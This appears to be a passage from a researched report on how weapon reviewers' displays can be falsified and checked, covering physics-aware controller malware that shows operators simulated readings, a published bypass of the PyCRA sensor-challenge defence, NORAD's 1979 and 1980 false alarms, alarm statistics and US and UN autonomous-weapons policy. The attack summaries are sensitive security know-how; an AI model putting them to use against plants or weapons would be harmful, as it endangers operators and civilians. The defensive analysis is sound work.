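One defence is to disguise the readings in a way the attacker can't predict. For example, the sensor can multiply its reading by a secret factor, such as 1.25, and the control room can divide by the same factor. An attacker who subtracts 50 units from the disguised reading to hide a 50-unit pressure rise removes only 40 from the final one, so 10 units of the rise remain visible. The controller's commands don't change, so the plant runs as smoothly as before. But the disguise fails if the attacker can alter the reading before the multiplication, for example by cooling a temperature sensor with ice.

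Another defence is to keep changing the plant's behaviour so that the attacker's model goes out of date. Porter and colleagues note that this can in principle expose every type of attack they consider, including some that watermarks miss, but only in plants whose behaviour the owner can change.

### Malware that calculates the expected readings

Stuxnet's recording could not reflect an operator's new commands. Garcia, Sadeghi and colleagues (2017), in *Hey, My Malware Knows Physics!*, built malware without this weakness. It sits in a controller's firmware, the basic software beneath the plant's own program, and intercepts outgoing commands and incoming readings. It sends harmful commands to the equipment, simulates what the legitimate commands would have done, and shows the operator the simulated readings.

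The malware was tested on a laboratory power grid with three generators and nine controllers. In one attack, it opened and closed a circuit breaker three times within ten seconds. The grid's frequency and voltage briefly left their permitted ranges, but the grid recovered. Meanwhile, the operator's screen showed a small, everyday disturbance. The malware was designed to show this disturbance because people near the equipment might hear a noise, and a perfectly calm screen would then look suspicious.

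The second attack did more damage. American grids run at 60 hertz, and the laboratory's safe range was 59.5 to 61. The malware set the target frequency to 62, and the grid became seriously unstable while the display showed normal operation.

A watermark added to the commands by the control room would probably not have exposed this malware. The malware reads those commands before it simulates the plant, so the simulated readings would also include the response to the watermark. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and Sinopoli, 2017) explicitly assumes that the attacker can't read the commands. Encryption can prevent an attacker on the network from reading them, but a controller has to decrypt its commands to carry them out, so encryption doesn't protect against malware inside the controller.

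Garcia and colleagues assume that the operator can see the grid only through the display, which gives the attacker an important advantage. They didn't test whether people would notice anything, and they accept that small irregularities in the false readings might make an experienced operator suspicious. However, the attacker needs to model only the part of the plant that the attack affects, which could be as little as one pump and one sensor.

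### Challenging the sensor itself

A defender can also run random tests on active sensors, such as radar, ultrasound and laser scanners, which emit a signal and measure what comes back. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes PyCRA, a system that changes what the sensor emits at random moments, for instance by silencing it. When the sensor goes silent, real reflections stop too, so if a signal still arrives, someone else is sending it.

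The attacker can try to copy the silence, but needs time to notice it and switch off their own transmitter, because no physical device can react instantly. PyCRA looks for the leftover signal during that delay. It was demonstrated on magnetic sensors like those that measure wheel speed in a car's anti-lock brakes. In a simulated attack, a false signal to the right rear wheel's sensor sent a car skidding off an icy road.

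*Sampling Race* (2016), by Shin, Son and colleagues, showed how to bypass PyCRA completely, both in theory and on a medical device that counts drops of fluid. The attack needed only a cheap microcontroller and a couple of crude electrical parts. A digital sensor measures at intervals, so an attacker who measures faster can notice when the sensor's signal stops and react before the next measurement. A faster sensor makes this harder, but the attacker can buy faster equipment too.

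PyCRA also assumes that the object being measured is genuine. A decoy reflects radar normally and stops reflecting when the radar stops transmitting, so it passes the test.

### What a weapon's model can predict

A weapon's own movement is the easiest part of a reviewer's view to test, because it obeys equations that engineers know well. A drone's accelerometers measure how its speed changes, and software can use these measurements to predict its position without any radio signal. If the software predicts that the drone has moved 300 metres but the map shows 450, the difference of 150 metres, called the residual, should trigger an alarm.

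The predicted position becomes less accurate with time. A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. The alarm has to allow for this growing error, so an attacker who shifts the satellite position slowly, as the Texas team did with the yacht, is harder to catch than one who shifts it suddenly.

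The same equations can test whether an abort has worked. If the display shows that a drone has turned away, the drone's reported positions should begin to curve within a few seconds. This test would detect an attack that falsifies only the abort message, but an attacker who also controls the reported positions could calculate a plausible turn, much as the malware in the laboratory calculated plausible voltages.

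The operator's software can test a camera by telling it to move, since a camera emits no signal that the software could vary instead. If the camera has a 20-degree field of view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide, a 2-degree turn shifts the scene by about 190 pixels. If the software picks the moment and direction at random, a replay of yesterday's footage will stay still or move the wrong way. This would catch even a replay that a compromised camera has signed with the current time, because it tests the picture rather than the signature.

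An attacker who can read the movement command could shift the recording to match, provided the recording shows more of the scene than the screen does. This is harder to fake convincingly when the drone is flying, because nearby walls move across the picture faster than distant ones. The attacker would then need a three-dimensional model of the courtyard and software to redraw it in real time. The test can also make the camera lose its target if it turns away at the wrong moment.

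Physics puts some limits on what a target can be. An object that reaches 2,000 metres a second isn't an airliner, even if it is labelled as one, and software can reject a track that turns more sharply than any aircraft could. But two jets of the same type fly in the same way whichever air force owns them. An attacker who changes the label from friendly to hostile and leaves the speed, height and course alone creates no discrepancy for a physics test to detect. At Minab, the building's location and shape could have matched the database exactly without showing that it was a school.

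Residual tests compare data with a prediction, but no equation predicts who is inside a building or which side a vehicle belongs to. Watermarking requires the defender to make small changes to the system being observed, and a reviewer can't send commands to a target. The closest equivalent is in air defence, where friendly aircraft are supposed to answer a coded radio challenge. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but one that doesn't answer could be an enemy, an airliner without the military equipment, or a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed.

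## Independent evidence and what to do when a check fails

To find out whose aircraft is on the screen or who is inside a building, a reviewer needs an independent channel, a source of evidence that shares no sensor, software or network with the display. An independent channel can also expose attacks that every check in the earlier coverage table misses. For example, a rebroadcast satellite signal doesn't change what a soldier sees through binoculars.

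### When two sources are really one

Two devices that look separate can still give false readings for the same reason. A useful test is to list everything that could make the display false, then identify which of those causes would make the second source false in the same way.

Suppose a reviewer checks a target with a second drone from a different manufacturer. The cameras, radios and control software all differ, but both ground stations take hospital locations from the same map database. If someone has deleted a hospital from the database, both screens will show an ordinary building.

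A shared network can make one report look like two independent ones. For example, an air-defence battery might send a track to its headquarters, which forwards it to a neighbouring battery. If the first crew then phones to ask whether the neighbours can see the aircraft, the neighbours will look at their screen and say yes, even though it is only showing the first crew's report. Such links are hard to rule out because, as GAO points out, American weapons connect to networks that may connect to many other systems.

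Malware can also be on both machines, as fast16 was when it spread to neighbouring computers.

A rough calculation shows how much sharing matters. Suppose an attack leaves the second source untouched 80 per cent of the time, the reviewer looks at it 90 per cent of the time, and a reviewer who looks spots the mismatch 83 per cent of the time, about the rate at which the drone operators judged their checks correctly. The second source then exposes

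0.8 × 0.9 × 0.83 ≈ 0.60,

or 60 per cent of attacks. If a shared network means that only 20 per cent of attacks leave the second source untouched, the figure drops to 15 per cent. Training can improve only the other two numbers.

### Satellites and radar must agree

American missile warning has relied on independent channels for decades. Satellites look for the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then look for the missile itself. The system's failures are unusually well documented, and the main account is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980).

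The military calls this dual phenomenology because the two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects. Some events in the atmosphere and on the ground look like a rocket motor to a satellite but give a radar nothing to track. Radar produces different false alarms. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a missile launched from a submarine, when there had been no launch for a satellite to detect.

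The United States still requires two different information sources to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before launching a retaliatory strike, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. US Strategic Command also uses this two-source principle to set the threat level after a satellite detects a possible launch, as the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* explains.

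The rule delays a response. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and the northern radars detect it several minutes after the satellites do, so a government has time to wait for the radars to confirm or contradict the satellite warning. Submarine-launched missiles leave less time, although the coastal radars should detect them within minutes of launch.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

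On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of missile attack, reported a mass Soviet raid because a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. According to the National Security Archive, which has published declassified documents on the incident, the simulation came from software that was being tested. Its collection *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. The popular version, repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The Archive calls this a distortion and says there was no wrong tape.

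Either way, the screens showed a realistic attack because the simulation was designed to look real. The system also automatically sent the warning to other command centres, so an officer who phoned one of them for confirmation could have reached someone looking at the same false data. The warning centre instead contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. Some officers had doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

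The next failure was much less realistic. At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and the duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Later, the Pentagon's command centre also received a warning.

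The cause was a faulty chip. To show that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the command posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. The chip was in the equipment that sent out NORAD's conclusions after the satellite and radar data had been combined, so the independence of the two sensors did not protect the message.

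Air Force staff told the senators' investigators that all the command posts had rejected the warning within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Only the sensor check would have helped much in 1979, when the false attack was coherent and had gone out widely. A competent attacker would also make the numbers plausible and send everyone the same ones.

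Officers could check the sensors because the satellites and one type of coastal radar sent their data directly to both NORAD and the three other main command posts. The duty officers at those three posts therefore had two separate calculations of a submarine attack. Data from the other radars reached them only through NORAD.

On 6 June, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault behind the false warnings. The warnings came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Afterwards NORAD changed the format of the line-test message so that it no longer included a missile count. It also installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which it previously had no way of knowing. Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now the officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor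 data first under most conditions.

Hart and Goldwater defend the decision to start the engines because it made the bombers easier to save if the attack was real, and the crews could switch the engines off again. The same approach would suit automated weapons. A crew can turn a launcher or move a drone closer on the evidence of one channel, and wait for confirmation from a second channel before doing anything it can't undo.

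### A second opinion for a weapon reviewer

There is little public research on which independent channels drone and air-defence crews use or how long they take, so the times below are rough estimates.

| Second source | What it could settle | What it may share with the display | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermal camera on the same drone | Whether a vehicle is a decoy | Radio link, ground station | Seconds |
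| Another drone | What is at the site now | Map data, satellite navigation, control network | 2 minutes from 10 km away at 300 km/h |
| A soldier who can see the target | Who is there and what they are doing | Radio network, a wrong position on the map | Under a minute if someone is already there |
| A neighbouring battery's radar | Whether an aircraft or missile exists | Tracks forwarded from the first battery | Under a minute by voice |
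| A list of protected sites on an offline device | Whether a building is a hospital or school | The original survey | Seconds |

The thermal camera is the fastest of these, but it is a poor defence against a falsified display. Although it can expose an inflatable tank, its pictures reach the reviewer over the same link and through the same computer as the ordinary camera's, so malware in the ground station could falsify both.

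Voice confirmation is useful because it brings in another person, provided that person has looked at something different. The reviewer should ask what the other crew's own radar shows at a given position without suggesting the answer, since a question like "Can you confirm the hostile aircraft?" makes a yes more likely. Software can now imitate a familiar voice, so the crews would also need code words agreed in advance and a radio that doesn't use the suspect network.

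If a building has stood for years, staff can do a second check the day before a strike. This adds almost no delay, so skipping it to save a minute would be reckless. The early check can establish what the building is, but it can't show who has gone in since, so the reviewer must check who is nearby just before the strike.

An air-defence crew can't spread out its checks like this. If a missile flies for four minutes and the radar detects it after one, a 40-second call to a neighbour uses more than a fifth of the remaining three minutes. A Patriot battery may also have no neighbour within reach.

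### Hold fire, take over or carry on

When a check fails, the crew knows something may be wrong with the display but often doesn't know what. The crew can hold fire, switch to manual control or continue as if the display were accurate.

The best choice depends on which mistake would be worse. Let *p* be the chance that the threat or target is real, *H* the harm from wrongly holding fire, and *F* the harm from wrongly firing. Firing does less expected harm when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

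*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

Suppose a radar shows a missile heading for a base, where it would kill 20 people. If the track is really a friendly aircraft, firing will kill its two crew. To minimise expected deaths, the defenders should fire if the probability that the missile is real is above 2/22, so even a 10 per cent chance is enough. Suppose instead that a drone's operator sees what looks like a parked missile launcher. If it is real, waiting an hour will lead to one death on average, while a strike on the wrong building would kill 20 people. The threshold for striking is then 20/21, or about 95 per cent.

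These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the law, the risk of starting a wider war and much else. But it shows why a single rule for all weapons would be a mistake. Holding fire is a sensible default for most offensive strikes, where it usually means a delay. In missile defence, the same default would let real missiles through whenever a check failed.

Manual control takes aiming or target selection away from software that may be faulty, but it doesn't change what the operator sees. Staff at Norsk Hydro could run the plant by hand because they were standing in it, whereas a drone operator who takes over manually still has the same suspect screen. Manual control is most useful to people who can also see the scene directly, such as a gunner beside the gun or a ship's crew who can look out of the window. It is usually too slow against ballistic missiles.

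Some weapons let the crew delay the decision. A drone can circle while someone finds a second source. A Patriot air-defence crew can launch an interceptor and keep checking while it flies, because the operator can abort after launch. This gives the crew extra seconds, but only if the abort command works and the abort indicator is accurate.

### Alarms as a way to stop a weapon

If a failed check stops the weapon, an attacker can stop the weapon by making the check fail, which is much easier than producing a convincing false picture. Changing a single bit of signed data invalidates its digital signature, so an attacker on the network could make every group of video frames fail without understanding any of them. An enemy planning a missile attack could do this to an air-defence battery just before launching. A better integrity check would then make the enemy's job easier if the battery holds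 fire whenever a check fails.

Crews who see many false alarms may instead start ignoring them. Hart and Goldwater had a similar worry. The officers of June 1980 quickly recognised the false data, but there was "an air of confusion" afterwards while everyone looked for the source. The senators asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first, but did not have an answer.

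Even without an enemy causing them, most alarms will probably be false, because attacks on displays are rare. Suppose an attacker falsifies the display in one engagement per 1,000. A check detects 60 per cent of these attacks, and it also fails in 1 per cent of engagements where the display is true. In 100,000 engagements there are 100 attacks, and the check catches 60 of them. It also raises about 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

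60 / (60 + 999) ≈ 5.7 per cent.

A reviewer who dismissed every alarm would be right about 94 per cent of the time and would miss every attack.

If interference raised the false-alarm rate from 1 to 10 per cent, only about 0.6 per cent of alarms would indicate a false picture. The share is higher when attacks are more common. In the earlier example, the attacker falsified the view in 2.5 per cent of all engagements, so with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about 61 per cent of alarms would be real. The same warning should therefore worry a crew much more during a war with a capable enemy than on a quiet exercise.

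From January 1979 to June 1980, missile warning officers held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, or nearly two a week. They held another 3,703 for routine reasons, almost seven a day. Four incidents went on to the next stage, a threat assessment conference. None of the four was an attack, though one was a real launch in a Soviet training exercise. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained of a "complacency" about handling false alerts, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. People who had been through thousands of conferences probably had become a little complacent.

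Combining two checks can make an alarm more likely to be real. Suppose both checks have the rates above, their errors are independent, and the weapon stops only if both fail. False alarms drop to 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or one in 10,000 true displays, and about 78 per cent of alarms are then real. But only 36 per cent of attacks are detected, because both checks have to catch the same attack. If either check can stop the weapon, detection rises to 84 per cent, but only about 4 per cent of alarms are real.

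A better arrangement is probably the one that Strategic Air Command adopted, in which a warning triggers a comparison with independent data before anyone acts on it. An attacker who causes an alarm then delays the crew by the length of a phone call or a second look. That delay is tolerable for a planned strike but much less so for a battery with two minutes left.

### Wrong strikes with the checks in place

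The earlier formula for the share of engagements that end in a wrong strike can include such checks. If they halt a share *s* of the attacks on the display, it becomes

*W* = *p* × [(1 − *f*) × *m* + *f* × (1 − *s*) × *d*].

The other letters mean what they did in the original formula, so *p* is again the share of engagements in which the machine errs. With the same invented numbers as before and *s* = 0.6,

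*W* = 0.05 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.012.

The checks reduce the share of wrong strikes from about 2.6 to 1.2 per cent, preventing about 142 wrong strikes in 10,000 engagements. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, they also interrupt about 98 engagements in which the display was true. That trade-off looks good for offensive strikes. But *W* counts only wrong strikes, so it leaves out any missile that gets through because a false alarm stopped an interceptor.

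The improvement also depends on people acting on the alarm. If reviewers override half of the correct alarms, *s* falls to 0.3 and *W* rises to about 1.9 per cent, which removes roughly half of the benefit.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), doesn't mention the integrity of the operator's display.

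The directive requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", give "transparent feedback on system status", and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A replay of yesterday's readings could meet the first requirement. "Transparent" might mean true, but the directive doesn't define the word or require any test of whether the feedback is current and unaltered.

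Other passages cover the problem indirectly. The directive requires cyber security and protection against tampering, and it calls for realistic tests against enemies who adapt. Its definition of a failure includes cyber attacks, spoofing and decoys. A determined tester could cite these passages to justify showing a crew a false picture and measuring who notices, but is not required to run such a test.

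The directive requires a weapon to end an engagement or get more input from the operator if it can't complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. This is reasonable when the operator can see what is happening. When the display is false, the operator's input may make things worse, and a weapon with a false satellite position may not detect that it has left its area. The directive doesn't say what to do when a display check fails, but it does say that reducing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

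The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a separate targeting platform such as Maven might fall outside it even while supplying everything a reviewer sees. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system would require a new definition. Adopting one would probably do more for the integrity of displays than adding to the directive's wording on interfaces.

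The directive also exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the extra approval by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need. These weapons protect bases and crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks. They still have to meet the design rules, but their crews have the least time to look for a second source.

### Revisions in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), doesn't mention displays either. It calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary. A reviewer with a falsified display has lost that ability, so the update could build on this definition to cover displays.

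The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text seems to be public. Outsiders may not learn much even once one is published, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

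In June the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, a way to intervene or stop, and a fail-safe route to manual control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also describes a requirement to keep records of the data and logic behind each target. If those records included what the reviewer saw, investigators could compare it with the sensor data afterwards.

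The draft bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses. Data from it might eventually replace invented base rates with real ones, at least inside the Pentagon. But it would assign realistic testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds.

### The UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons at the UN under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. In November 2026, its review conference in Geneva failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

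Russia refused to accept "negotiate" in the final report. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which has no settled legal status. The drafting will continue until 2028, and a group of experts will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The talks have therefore produced no agreed rule on what a reviewer's display must show or how to verify it.
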